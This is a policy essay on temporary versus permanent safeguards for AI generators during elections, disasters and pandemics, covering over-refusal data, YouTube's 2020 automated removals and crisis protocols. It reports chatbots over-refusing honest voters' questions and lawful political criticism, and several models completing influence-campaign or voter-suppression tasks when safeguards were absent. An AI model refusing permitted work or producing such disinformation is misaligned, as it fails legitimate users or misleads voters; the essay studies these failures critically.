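Providers' announcements of new measures can be wrong as well as late. Before the 2024 European elections, Kayser-Bril found that two of the largest providers were not following measures they had recently announced (*Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*). In the first round of the 2026 tests, Ahmed found that one version of ChatGPT refused to make a convincing government memo, but a faster version made it. OpenAI had fixed this by October. A deployer should therefore test a new measure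 in every version of its product on the day the measure starts, and again whenever it releases a new model. The tests should include subjects just outside the rule, such as candidates when the rule is about ballots.

All these tests measure what a generator will make when a researcher asks, not how many people asked for such images before the vote.

### Permanent safeguards or temporary ones

Anthropic calls its election classifiers and its team of investigators an "always-on first line of defense". An *always-on safeguard* works the same way whatever is in the news. An *event-keyed measure* is one a deployer switches on, tightens or adds staff to because of a particular event. OpenAI's cartoon rule is mostly event-keyed, although the announcement gives no end date.

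The case for always-on safeguards is that offenders change their subject faster than companies change their rules. In 2020 attackers adapted their existing tools to use COVID-themed lures within days, so Microsoft advised defenders to track behaviour instead of lures. A rule about one subject also does not help against frauds that never mention it, such as the fake sales that spread during the lockdowns.

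Timing is also a problem, as with the recycled video of Hurricane Polo. Someone who wants a realistic picture of ballot fraud to post in November can generate it in June, so a cartoon rule that starts in October won't affect pictures people have already stored.

The harm from a fake and the cost of preventing it both depend on the date. A false notice that a polling station has moved can stop somebody from voting on election day but would do little damage months earlier. Reviewers are the clearest example of a measure whose cost depends on timing. On the hypothetical hurricane day, the team could read only about a fifth of the flags. No company would employ five times as many reviewers all year to cover a few bad weeks, and it couldn't ask its existing reviewers to work double shifts for months.

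Deployers can resolve much of the disagreement by considering each measure separately. A measure should be permanent if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks on an ordinary day. Otherwise, the deployer needs to explain what the event changes: the amount of misuse, the harm from each miss, or the burden on legitimate users. A rule that allows only cartoon images of ballot fraud should probably be permanent, because few people need a realistic picture of ballot fraud in any month. A lower threshold for income documents might be justified only while a relief programme is taking applications.

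The cases from earlier years support this division:

| Case | Always-on safeguard | Event-keyed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Girl with the puppy, 2024 | A cartoon rule for rescue scenes might have worked | The same rule would have been in time if the first forecast of a major hurricane had triggered it |
| COVID-themed attacks, 2020 | Detection of known tools and behaviour | A list of pandemic words would have added little |
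| False claims for relief money, 2020 | Refusal to forge payslips and accounts | Extra reviewers from the day the programme opened |
| Campaign against Takaichi, 2025 | ChatGPT refused to help plan it, in an ordinary week | None needed |
| "Trolling Stone", 2025 | Detection of coordinated accounts | A month of extra staff after the arrest would have ended long before the pages appeared |
| Southport murders, 2024 | The only protection in the first hours | Extra staff from the next day |
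| Grok image button, 2025–26 | Limits on editing pictures of real people | A delayed launch |

Three of the entries are guesses about which safeguards would work against the same conduct now, because AI companies could not have used them in 2020, when few people had access to such models. With that caveat, permanent rules look better for deciding what a model will produce, and temporary arrangements for deciding where people spend their time. The case for permanent rules is stronger for unscheduled events, because nobody can switch on a temporary rule beforehand.

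An influence operation that needs less human labour can run all year, which is another reason not to rely on event calendars alone. In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether its models could run an influence campaign from start to finish without human prompting. The latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards in place, but without them Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview completed more than half.

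### A plan for the 2027 hurricane season

Consider a deployer with a text and image model and users in the United States, Mexico and the Caribbean. The Atlantic season starts on 1 June 2027, and the deployer wants everything ready by mid-May. It divides the work by measure:

| Measure | Written | Tested | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | A list of disaster agencies and official relief funds for each country and coastal US state, in English, Spanish, French and Haitian Creole | Staff open every link monthly, and daily during a storm | Permission to replace a dead link the same day |
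| Provenance marks | Instructions for fact-checkers on how to check an image | Marks survive cropping, screenshots and reposting | In force all year |
| Reviewers | A guide with last season's scams next to real appeals that resemble them | A one-day drill with 3,000 flags | Overtime, and a second team borrowed from other subjects |
| Thresholds | A higher setting for storms and a lower one for income documents when a relief programme opens | Text from past storms that the classifier has never seen | The number of false positives that one miss is worth |
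| Stylised images | A rule for realistic scenes of flood victims and rescues | 300 scenes to stylise and 300 to leave alone | Exemptions for news organisations and rescue trainers |
| Rate limits | A daily limit on aid applications in different names | Last season's logs, to count the aid workers it would have stopped | A way for charities to get a higher limit within hours |
| Refusals | A ban on forged payslips, damage reports and agency letters | Paired harmful and legitimate requests in all four languages | In force all year |
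| Withdrawal | The conditions for switching off edits to uploaded photographs | Engineers switch the feature off and on again in a test system | Who may give the order, and a deputy |

The deployer can do most of the writing in January and February, while reviewers still remember the previous season, and run the tests in March and April. Native speakers should write the Haitian Creole requests, because translated English prompts may not resemble what a survivor or a scammer in Haiti would type. The deployer also needs to check how many legitimate requests the image rule catches before deciding whether to run it all year or only when forecasters predict a major hurricane.

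The drill should include overlapping events that make it unclear which team is responsible. Mississippi elects a governor in November 2027, so one scenario could have a hurricane hit the state's coast that October and a relief programme open a week later. The deployer would then find out which team handles an image like the one of the girl with the puppy, at a time when a mistake would do no harm.

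Before approving extra staff, deployers should calculate how many flags reviewers would face and how many they could read. On the hypothetical hurricane day, the higher threshold would catch 225 misuses and flag 2,997 legitimate requests, for a total of 3,222 flags. The normal team reads 1,000 flags a day, and a second team of the same size would bring that to 2,000. More than 1,200 flags a day would still go unread, or about 8,500 in a week, so the plan should specify which flags to leave unread. Reviewers could read flags in order of expected harm and drop any low-harm flag after three days, so that a suspicious donation page never waits behind a week of doubtful product reviews.

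The reviewers' guide should also include an instruction to read 100 random flags in the first hours of each storm, to check whether survivors' new wording is causing classifier errors.

The last item requires any model the deployer releases between June and November to first pass the same paired tests as the model it replaces, in all four languages. Otherwise, a new image or voice model released in September would arrive near the peak of the season without having gone through any of the spring's tests. This rule is more realistic than banning releases for months, which would be expensive and which a company under commercial pressure might ignore.

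## What event-keyed measures cost legitimate users and public debate

During an event, most of the people who run into a stricter safeguard have done nothing wrong. On the hypothetical hurricane day, the classifier flagged almost 5,000 legitimate requests even at its normal threshold. The people who send such requests are often dealing with the same agencies, documents and rumours as the offenders, so they use much the same words:

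| Who asks | Legitimate request | Misuse it resembles | What a refusal can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood survivor | An urgent appeal for money | A fake charity appeal | A missed rent payment or aid deadline |
| Person who suspects a scam | A check on a message pasted into the chat | Polishing a scam message | Money paid to the scammer |
| Journalist | A list of false claims about a candidate, to check them | Inventing such claims | A rumour that spreads unanswered |
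| Election official | A notice that a polling station has moved | A false notice to keep people from voting | Voters at the wrong building |
| Campaigner | A leaflet attacking an opponent's record | Covert propaganda | A missed print deadline |
| Satirist | A comic speech in a president's voice | Impersonation | A joke that is out of date |

A classifier that sees only the text can't tell an honest notice about a polling station from a false one, because the same wording can be true or false depending on the facts. By OpenAI's estimate, people use ChatGPT to check for scams more often than to run them, so a filter that reacted to scam text could mainly block potential victims seeking help. Restrictions could also affect professional users. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) report in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* that journalists, election officials, civil society groups and campaigns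 increasingly use AI for research and writing.

A refusal harms legitimate users most during the event, when they have little time and few alternatives. A voter who gets no answer about registration in March can call the election office the next day, but on the last day of registration the line may be busy until the deadline has passed. Offenders usually have more options. When ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the operation apparently went ahead without it. A survivor filling in an aid form may give up, not knowing that a different wording or another model would have worked.

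### YouTube's reliance on automated removal in 2020

AI companies don't appear to have published figures on wrongful refusals before and after tightening a filter during an event. The closest natural experiment took place at YouTube, where software normally flags videos and people check them. In March 2020, YouTube began sending many of its human reviewers home because of the pandemic. Its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose to let the software remove many videos without a human check, knowing that some of them broke no rule. The alternative was to remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have left more harmful videos online.

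The figures for late 2019 come from Tubefilter (2020). The figures for the first half of 2020 come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The 2022 figures come from YouTube's owner, Google (2022).

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Appeals that succeeded |
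|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 24,000 | 22% |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% |
| July–September 2022 | 5.6 million | 271,000 | 29,000 | 11% |

YouTube's video removals nearly doubled in the second quarter of 2020, and so did the share of appeals that succeeded. The company accepted the lowest accuracy in the areas it considered most sensitive, such as violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. It removed dares and other innocent videos that its systems had flagged as possibly dangerous to children.

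Lockdowns also changed what people uploaded, so the loss of reviewers may not explain the whole rise in removals. But that loss is the most likely reason for the rise in successful appeals. The number of removals alone doesn't explain that rise. In a later quarter covered by Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube removed 9.5 million videos, almost as many as in spring 2020, but only 15% of appeals succeeded.

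Nobody knows how many of the 11.4 million removals were mistakes. The 161,000 reinstated videos, or 1.4% of the total, are a minimum. If videos whose owners didn't appeal were wrongly removed as often as those whose owners did, the number would be about 5.6 million. That is probably too high, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But YouTube says that in a normal quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos the software has flagged, and in spring 2020 many such videos went without a review. The true number of mistakes could therefore be far above 161,000.

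YouTube reduced the harm by assigning extra staff to appeals and mostly ceasing to issue strikes, the penalties that can lead to a channel's removal, for videos no human had reviewed. In September 2020 it began bringing reviewers back. Tubefilter reported that YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said machines couldn't be as precise as people.

Facebook and Instagram users had less protection. The digital rights group EFF found that both services warned users they might not consider appeals during the pandemic. For the second quarter of 2020, the services reported very few appeals on Facebook and none on Instagram. A company could mistake zero appeals for perfect accuracy, when in fact users had no way to report a mistake.

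### Wrong rules and wrongly applied rules

On 8 February 2021, Facebook began removing posts that claimed COVID-19 was man-made or manufactured. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), which Facebook updated for more than a year, lists this claim among several that the company banned after consulting the World Health Organization and other health bodies. Facebook could also remove accounts, pages and groups that repeated the banned claims. On 26 May, 107 days later, it dropped this ban because investigations into the origin of the disease were still going on, although nobody had proved the claim.

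The company announced other bans that day, including one on the claim that vaccines cause autism, and the update in May didn't lift them. Its mistake was to treat an open question the same way as a claim that scientists had tested for decades.

Facebook already had a milder measure, which was to put warning labels on posts that fact-checkers had rated false. Rosen reports that 95% of the time, people who saw the labels didn't go on to view the post. Some would have scrolled past anyway, so the labels' effect was probably smaller. But a company can take a label off when the evidence changes, and the post is still there. The May update didn't mention restoring posts or accounts that Facebook had removed under the old rule.

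YouTube made a different kind of mistake with videos of dares. Its rule against endangering children was sensible, but its software applied the rule to the wrong videos. Better classifiers, more reviewers and a working appeals process reduce such mistakes, but they don't fix a bad rule. Suppose a rule forbids a model to argue that a virus came from a laboratory, and the model refuses 1,000 requests, all of which did ask for that argument. The classifier's precision is 100% when measured against the rule. But if the rule is wrong, all 1,000 refusals are wrongful, and anyone who appeals will only get a second reviewer applying the same rule.

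Rules are most likely to be wrong when they depend on facts that people are still investigating, which is common in the first weeks of an epidemic or after an attack. Rules about conduct are more likely to stay right as the facts become clearer. For example, wherever the virus came from, a ban on forging letters from a health agency would have been right in both February and May 2021.

### How often chatbots refuse political questions

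Chatbot makers had good reason to restrict election answers in 2024. Democracy Reporting International's *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation* describes tests before that year's European Parliament elections in which Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot each got 27 of 100 answers partly or completely wrong, including some about registration dates. The group had advised companies to make their chatbots link to official sources rather than generate any information. Google responded that it would restrict answers.

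Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, in *(S)elected Moderation*, measured the result for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that audits technology companies. They wrote 100 questions that ordinary citizens might ask, half about the European elections and half about the coming US vote, and translated them into ten languages. In July 2024 they put each version to Copilot twice. It refused about half, but the rate varied greatly by language:

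| Language | European election questions refused | US election questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 96% |
| Polish | 80% | 68% |
| French | 72% | 74% |
| German | 28% | About 20% |

Gemini's website refused 98 of the 100 questions in a smaller test across five languages. ChatGPT had no such filter and answered most of them.

Romano and colleagues regard refusal as a necessary safeguard, so they criticise Copilot for refusing too little in German. But their figures also measure over-blocking, because the questions imitate those of honest voters. One question was whether voting in European elections is compulsory. ChatGPT said it wasn't compulsory in any member state, although it is in five. A voter could therefore get a wrong answer from one chatbot and no answer from another, when a link to an official page would have been better than either.

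Copilot's filter seems to have reacted to wording more than to risk. In European questions, changing "Euro" to "European parliamentary" raised the refusal rate from 62% to 81%. The filter also still refused questions about the European elections more than five weeks after the polls closed, when wrong voting instructions could no longer do any damage.

By June 2026, refusals of this sort had nearly disappeared from tests. De la Fuente and colleagues, working for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, asked six chatbots typical voters' questions about ten US states. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete and 29% were incomplete, outdated or wrong, so practically none were refusals. However, the researchers reached five of the six models through an API, the connection software developers use, which may lack the filters on a company's website or app. In 2024, for example, Gemini's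 election filter worked only on the website.

Requests for political criticism still meet more resistance. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested ten models from American and Chinese companies by asking for material such as protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that allow such criticism and 34% about countries that restrict it (The Next Web, *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*). All the requests came from an internet address in Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applied. Claude, for example, would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles but not one criticising the leader of China or the king of Thailand (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*).

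The Board couldn't determine the cause. The models may have absorbed a bias from their training data, or the companies may have been cautious about legal risks. The study didn't cover any particular event, but people tend to need protest flyers just after one. Even at the lower figure, about one in seven requests for lawful criticism failed.

Refusals are much rarer when the material is neutral. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) repeatedly tested AI systems on Wikipedia text between July and September 2025. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.4% of the text, and DeepSeek's models refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. A deployer could repeat a fixed test like this before, during and after an event to see whether a new filter changed these rates.

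Uneven refusals can also make a company look partisan. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models how voters viewed the two main candidates in the 2024 US election. Claude 3 Haiku often declined to answer about Kamala Harris and referred the researchers to official sources, but gave usable answers about Donald Trump. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024), the three models that refused most often were much more likely to refuse when the prompt asked for a right-wing persona than for a left-wing one. These models are all old, and the second study asked for disinformation, so many of its refusals were correct. But if a model refuses one campaign and not its opponent, the refused campaign has a legitimate complaint, whatever the cause.

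Comparable tests of requests from disaster survivors do not appear to exist. Nobody outside the companies knows how often a chatbot refuses to help with a real appeal for money after a flood.

### Pandemic speech laws and pressure from governments

Governments restricted speech during the pandemic too, often with much heavier penalties. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) counts 409 laws, policies and proposals on false or harmful online information. The number covering public health rose from 12 in 2019 to 36 in 2020 and 89 by 2025.

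These cumulative totals include expired measures. Sixteen temporary COVID measures ended with the emergency, so at most 73 of the 89 are still in force. The increase after 2020 also includes measures that cover health among other subjects, such as a bill introduced in the Philippines in 2025 against false information in general.

Across the collection, 59% of the measures allow prison sentences, while only 26% provide for a correction. A quarter give some authority the power to decide whether a claim is true. Abbas and colleagues find that countries with less political freedom tend to give their authorities somewhat stronger powers, although the link is fairly weak (correlation of −0.35).

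An official who decides what is false can treat criticism as falsehood. In March 2020, Hungary introduced prison terms of up to five years for spreading falsehoods that hampered its epidemic response. That May, police detained a man who had called the prime minister a tyrant on Facebook, then released him without charge. Courts have since rejected some powers of this kind. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down rules that let an official unit identify false information about the Indian government, and in November 2025 Mongolia's Constitutional Court invalidated a criminal law on false information.

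In the United States, the dispute concerns informal government pressure on companies. Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued the federal government, alleging that officials had coerced social networks into removing posts about subjects including COVID-19 and the 2020 election. A district court issued an injunction against the government, and an appeals court upheld most of it. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision in 2024 because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the government caused their harm. It did not decide whether officials had broken the law.

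The parties settled in March 2026 without the government admitting wrongdoing. For ten years, the *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the Surgeon General and two federal agencies from threatening to punish social media companies unless they remove lawful posts. It protects only the plaintiffs' posts on five named services, and officials may still tell a company that a post is wrong.

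The Louisiana Attorney General presents the settlement as the end of a fight against what three dissenting Supreme Court justices had called "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign". Techdirt's *The Missouri v. Biden ‘Settlement’ Is A Fake Victory* argues that the plaintiffs lost in the Supreme Court and that a friendly administration then gave them a win. The settlement is weak evidence about what officials did in 2021, because the administration that signed it had already accused its predecessor of censorship, so nobody in the case had much reason to defend the earlier officials.

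None of the five services is a chatbot, so the decree doesn't protect an AI company if one of these agencies contacts it during the next epidemic. Pressure can also come from the opposite direction. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) describes a policy that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, proposed in July 2026 against AI companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. If a deployer adopts an emergency rule at an official's request, a later government could call the same rule a distortion. Deployers should record who asked for each rule and what evidence they gave.

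### The civil-liberties argument and the reply

Critics of emergency measures object that they restrict lawful speech in ways the public can't easily see. A chatbot's refusal to write a flyer is harder to dispute than YouTube's removal of a video, because the video's owner knows what was removed, while the flyer may never exist. The Oversight Board warns that users may be experiencing "free speech infringements by proxy", with little transparency. A filter can also remain in place after the emergency it was built for, and a government may then ask the company to use it on the government's critics.

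One argument for these measures is that doing nothing also silences people. A fake election office notice can cause someone to lose their vote. The fake image of Arsen Ostrovsky after the Bondi Beach attack may have made other survivors reluctant to speak in public. Women whom Grok users undressed in generated images had a similar reason to stop posting photographs. In each case the person silenced is not the model's user, so a count of refused requests would leave them out.

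Both arguments are sound, but they mostly concern different requests. In July 2024, Romano and colleagues asked 11 models, through APIs, for a strategy to dissuade Dutch voters from taking part in the European elections. Five models from OpenAI and Google suggested ways to do it, and one of Google's recommended false claims about registration deadlines. That same month, Gemini's website was refusing 98% of ordinary election questions. Google was restricting honest voters while anyone with API access could still make the most harmful request. The website's filter did block requests for campaign strategies like this one, but a much narrower filter could have done so too.

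Some requests are difficult even under a narrow rule. A satirical speech in a candidate's voice becomes impersonation when listeners don't know it is a joke, and the user may not control where it ends up. An audible or visible label burdens the satirist less than a refusal, though people can remove the label.

### Ways to reduce wrongful refusals

The most effective step is to write rules that prohibit a particular output rather than a whole subject. A rule against notices that falsely claim to come from an election office doesn't affect someone asking whether voting is compulsory, while a filter triggered by the word "election" affects both the notices and the question. If the facts of an event are still uncertain, the model's answer can include what investigators know so far and the date of that information, which avoids Facebook's mistake of banning one side of an open question.

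Users also need to know why they were refused. In 2024, Copilot replied "Looks like I can't respond to this topic" and offered search results. A more useful message would name the rule, link to the official source and offer human review. The deployer can name the rule without revealing which words triggered the classifier, so a scammer learns little. Reviews have to be quick, because a decision after the aid deadline doesn't help the survivor. A deployer could also adopt YouTube's policy on strikes, so that automatic refusals don't count towards a ban until somebody has checked them.

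Exemptions help people whose honest work looks most like misuse. Abbas and colleagues note that some laws protect satire, quotation, public-interest reporting and good-faith mistakes. A deployer could let verified election offices draft notices about polling stations, and let newsrooms reproduce false claims to debunk them. But verification favours large organisations over freelancers and over survivors, who have no press card. Official status does not guarantee honesty either, since Iran's supreme leader and Israel's foreign minister both shared AI-made war scenes in 2025. An exemption should therefore cover only one type of output that the user's job requires, and the deployer should be able to withdraw it.

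Each language needs its own tests. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Claude and GPT refused more questions about political figures in Chinese than in other languages, while Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most in Arabic. Tests that only count refusals miss incomplete and unclear answers. In the tests by de la Fuente and colleagues, the share of complete and accurate answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, and incomplete or unclear answers accounted for about two thirds of that drop. A Spanish speaker might learn how to vote by mail but not the deadline. Outside testers can help find such gaps. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based research group, says its work on regional elections in 2024 led to substantial improvements in Copilot's German-language safeguards.

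Finally, deployers can publish their error rates. People can study what happened in 2020 only because YouTube publishes quarterly figures, but counts of successful appeals miss most mistakes. Suppose a deployer refuses 50,000 requests about a hurricane, 400 users appeal, and 200 of them win. If reviewers then read a random sample of 500 refusals and find that 150 were wrong, the true number of wrongful refusals is probably between 13,000 and 17,000, not 200. The deployer should also publish the rate for each language, using a large enough sample in each, because an overall rate of 30% could mean 10% in English and 60% in Haitian Creole.

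## When to start and end measures, and how to tell whether they worked

Rioting began in England on 30 July 2024, the day after the Southport murders, and ended on 7 August. Meta designated the whole UK a temporary high-risk location from 6 to 20 August, according to the Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025). The designation covered only the last two of the nine days of rioting and the 13 days that followed. While it lasted, Meta removed any call to bring weapons to a place in the UK. All three posts the Board reviewed, including one that urged people to smash mosques, appeared before the designation began.

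Meta had earlier set up an internal group to follow the riots, and within hours it had reduced the spread of some posts that named the wrong suspect. But the stronger measures depended on a decision that had no deadline. A written activation rule can prevent this kind of delay.

### What an activation rule should contain

The table gives a possible rule for the hypothetical deployer that was preparing for the 2027 hurricane season:

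| Part of the rule | Example | Likely result of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Who may declare an event | The safety manager on duty, or a named deputy | Late action, while staff look for someone with authority |
| Evidence | A forecast that a hurricane will reach a populated coast within three days, or an alarm on the chart of all scams that reviewers confirm in a random sample | Favouritism towards events in the headlines |
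| Countries and products | Every country in the forecast path; the company's app and its API | Favouritism towards large markets, and unprotected products |
| Level | One: links and extra reviewers. Two: cartoon images and rate limits. Three: no editing of uploaded photographs | A response that is too weak or too strong |
| Duration | 14 days. A different manager may renew it for 14 more, giving written reasons, up to 90 days in total | Permanent emergency powers |
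| Ending | Seven days of scams within the normal range, or the end date if that comes sooner | A measure that stays because nobody decides to end it |

The last two rows form a *sunset rule*, a date or condition, fixed in advance, on which a temporary measure ends.

A company can favour one place over another without meaning to. Suppose a hurricane threatens both Haiti and Florida. Without a rule about what evidence should trigger action, the company will probably act for Florida first, because its managers follow American news and it earns more money there. A fixed number of flags would be no fairer. Flagged scams in Haitian Creole could quadruple from two a day to eight and still not reach a trigger of 50 that someone chose with English in mind. Acting on the storm's forecast path, or on a rise compared with each language's own baseline, treats the two places more equally.

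To prevent late action, the Oversight Board asked Meta to choose criteria that would start its crisis protocol immediately. Under Meta's existing list, meeting a condition might or might not activate the protocol. Meta rejected the proposal in its report on the second half of 2025, arguing that it had to balance speed with consistency and stay flexible. The objection is reasonable because an automatic trigger will sometimes respond to an event that leads to nothing, as many tropical storms do. But a deployer could automate only the lowest level of response and let a manager decide whether to refuse requests or withdraw features. Links and extra reviewers barely affect legitimate users, so starting those measures unnecessarily does little harm.

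Before a measure begins, the deployer should also decide how it will end. The National Democratic Institute's action plan for platforms lists defining "de-escalation criteria" among the steps to take after a crisis. But by then, managers have a personal reason to delay lifting a measure. People will blame them if a harmful fake appears the day after they lift it, whereas few people notice a measure that stays a month too long.

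Meta also keeps banks of images that break its rules, and its software acts on copies of them. When an image in a bank suddenly matches a very large number of posts, Meta pauses enforcement so that staff can check whether the image belongs there. If they don't finish in time, enforcement against that image stops permanently. A deployer could similarly have any temporary measure end automatically unless a manager signs a renewal. A busy team might forget to renew a useful measure, so the system should remind the manager a few days before it ends.

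### How existing protocols compare

Meta's *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2023), its public description of the system it announced in August 2022, gives no criteria for activating the system, no time limit and no rule for ending it. Meta's *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2025) gives some detail about a related framework, in which staff consider how much user reports have risen, whether the usual tools can track the trend, and whether normal enforcement has gaps before they designate a crisis. These signals mostly appear after harmful posts have started to spread.

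The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, has a narrower protocol. It covers attacks in which the perpetrator's own footage or similar material is spreading online. Member companies share hashes, digital fingerprints that let software recognise copies of a file.

The EU's Digital Services Act has two crisis provisions. Under Article 36, the European Commission can require very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to reduce their contribution to a serious threat, but each company chooses how. Article 48 provides for voluntary protocols that the Commission and companies prepare in advance. Each protocol must set out how it is activated, how its duration is decided and how fundamental rights are protected, and must require a public report afterwards.

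The UK communications regulator Ofcom decided in June 2026 to recommend written crisis protocols for large social networks and some riskier small ones. Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) leaves each company to decide when its service faces a crisis.

| Protocol | Who declares a crisis | What counts | Time limit | Does it reach chatbots and image generators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Meta | A risk of imminent harm | None published | Its public description doesn't mention them |
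| GIFCT | GIFCT | An attacker's own material spreading online | Until sharing slows | Only through copies of known files |
| Article 36 | European Commission, on the advice of national regulators | A serious threat to public security or health | Three months, plus up to three more | Only within a very large platform or search engine |
| Article 48 | Set in each protocol | Extraordinary circumstances affecting public security or health | Set in each protocol | Only if the service counts as a platform or search engine |
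| Ofcom | Each company | A serious threat to public safety linked to a surge in certain illegal or harmful content | 90 days | Only if users can share content with each other |

By the end of 2025, the Commission had apparently never used Article 36. Ofcom's measures require amendments to its official codes. The government laid the draft amendments before Parliament on 18 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government laid draft amendments to illegal content and protection of children codes* (2026). Ofcom can issue them only after 40 days in Parliament, and they take effect 21 days after it does, according to its *Draft amendments No 2 to the Illegal content Codes of Practice*. The amendments therefore couldn't have applied before mid-August, and it is unclear whether they did by early December.

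Protocols also take a long time to write. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) shows that staff began work on the measures on 23 October 2024, prompted by the Southport riots, and published them on 9 June 2026. The requester pointed out that disorder in Belfast began the same day.

Some respondents to Ofcom's consultation feared that the measures would let the government declare an emergency and restrict speech. Leaving the decision to companies avoids that, but a company can declare too many crises. Ofcom accepts that some companies may put speed before accuracy and remove more lawful posts, but considers this risk proportionate because crises are rare. However, the 90-day limit applies to each crisis separately, so a company that declared four a year could keep its emergency measures on for 360 days. A deployer can prevent this in its own rule by limiting the total number of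 days that emergency measures can be on each year.

None of these protocols would help much with a fake relief fund after a hurricane. Ofcom excludes fraud because it is a persistent problem that needs routine action, and it excludes disasters and pandemics unless they have a direct link to illegal or harmful content. A company that offers only a chatbot or an image generator mostly falls outside all five protocols, so for now most deployers have to write their own rules. The Alan Turing Institute has called for a UK plan for AI in crises. In late 2025, the Commission was considering whether to designate ChatGPT's search function as a very large search engine. Ofcom has been investigating X over Grok since January 2026, but under its ordinary online-safety powers.

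### The fake video of Haifa

Declaring a crisis has little value if nothing changes afterwards. On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings, supposedly live from Haifa, Israel, which received more than 700,000 views. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* reports that six users complained about the video nine times, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. Software sent it to outside fact-checkers, who never got to it, although the news agency AFP had found a very similar video to be fake.

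Meta's crisis protocol was active throughout. The company had designated Israel in October 2023, 20 months earlier, and Iran at the start of the war, but it still assessed the fake video with its existing models and thresholds. The long conflict in Gaza may have justified keeping the protocol active for that long. Even so, a deployer should attach at least one action to each level of its rule and check after activation that the action is working.

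In March 2026, the Board ruled that Meta should have put a "High Risk AI" label on the video. It did not call for removal, because the video was unlikely to lead to imminent violence. Only Meta's in-house teams could apply this label, and they did not look at the video until the Board had selected the case. By then, they thought a label would no longer be relevant. The ordinary AI label relied on users to disclose that their videos were made with AI, which a fake news page had no reason to do.

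When the Board asked about the people behind the page, Meta investigated and disabled three accounts, which also removed the page. The page had been eligible to earn money from viewers. The Board argued that acting sooner on the accounts' behaviour could have prevented the harm. The case supports this view, because the accounts broke rules on spam and false identity that Meta could enforce without deciding whether the video was real.

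The Board asked Meta to look for dangerous falsehoods during crises without waiting for outside partners to report them. Meta replied on 8 May 2026 that it already did this, partly by having experts list harmful claims ahead of critical events. The Board's co-chair, Mansour, objected in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that crises aren't limited to those Meta can predict. A list made in advance could help before an election but not in the first hours after an attack.

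### Why before-and-after counts mislead

A simple before-and-after comparison will make many useless measures look effective, because companies often start temporary measures near the peak of a surge, and surges fade by themselves. If Meta had counted violent posts about the UK riots in the weeks before and after its designation on 6 August, it would probably have found a large fall. But the riots ended the next day, so the posts would have declined even if Meta had done nothing.

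A *difference-in-differences* comparison uses a similar place without the measure to estimate what would have happened anyway. Suppose a hurricane hits two regions, and fraudsters in both use a model to write false applications for aid. The deployer limits how many names each account can use in the North, but not in the South. It reads random samples of requests from both regions to estimate how many false applications the model completes:

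| | Peak week, before the limit | Two weeks later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, with the limit | 400 | 160 | −240 (−60%) |
| South, without it | 300 | 180 | −120 (−40%) |

A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the limit prevented 240 false applications a week. Subtracting the South's fall of 120 reduces the estimate to 120. But the North had more misuse to begin with, and surges may fade by a similar proportion rather than a similar number. If misuse in the North had fallen by 40% without the limit, there would have been 240 false applications in the later week, which would mean the limit prevented 80. The deployer should choose between these calculations in advance, using data from past storms, so that it can't pick the more flattering result.

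Both estimates assume that misuse in the two regions would have followed the same trend without the limit. Nobody can observe this, but the deployer can check whether misuse rose and fell together in both regions in earlier weeks and during earlier storms. Other changes must also affect both regions equally. If a relief agency closes applications in the North, misuse there will fall for a reason unrelated to the limit. The deployer also has to measure misuse the same way in both regions, because extra reviewers in the North would find more of it and make the limit look less effective.

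Finally, the comparison is valid only if offenders don't move from one region to the other. Suppose 30 of the South's 180 false applications in the later week came from fraudsters who had switched to southern accounts to avoid the limit. Without them, the South would have fallen by half, to 150. The North would then have fallen to 200 without the limit, so the limit prevented only 40 applications there. Since 30 of those 40 moved to the South, the limit prevented only 10 applications overall.

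With only two regions, the deployer can't tell a real effect from chance. Even in the study of the May 2026 primaries, which covered 30 states, a few unusual states could have affected the result. A better approach is to choose at random which of many regions get a measure first. The deployer shouldn't withhold a safeguard it already knows is effective against serious harm, but it rarely knows this about a new rate limit.

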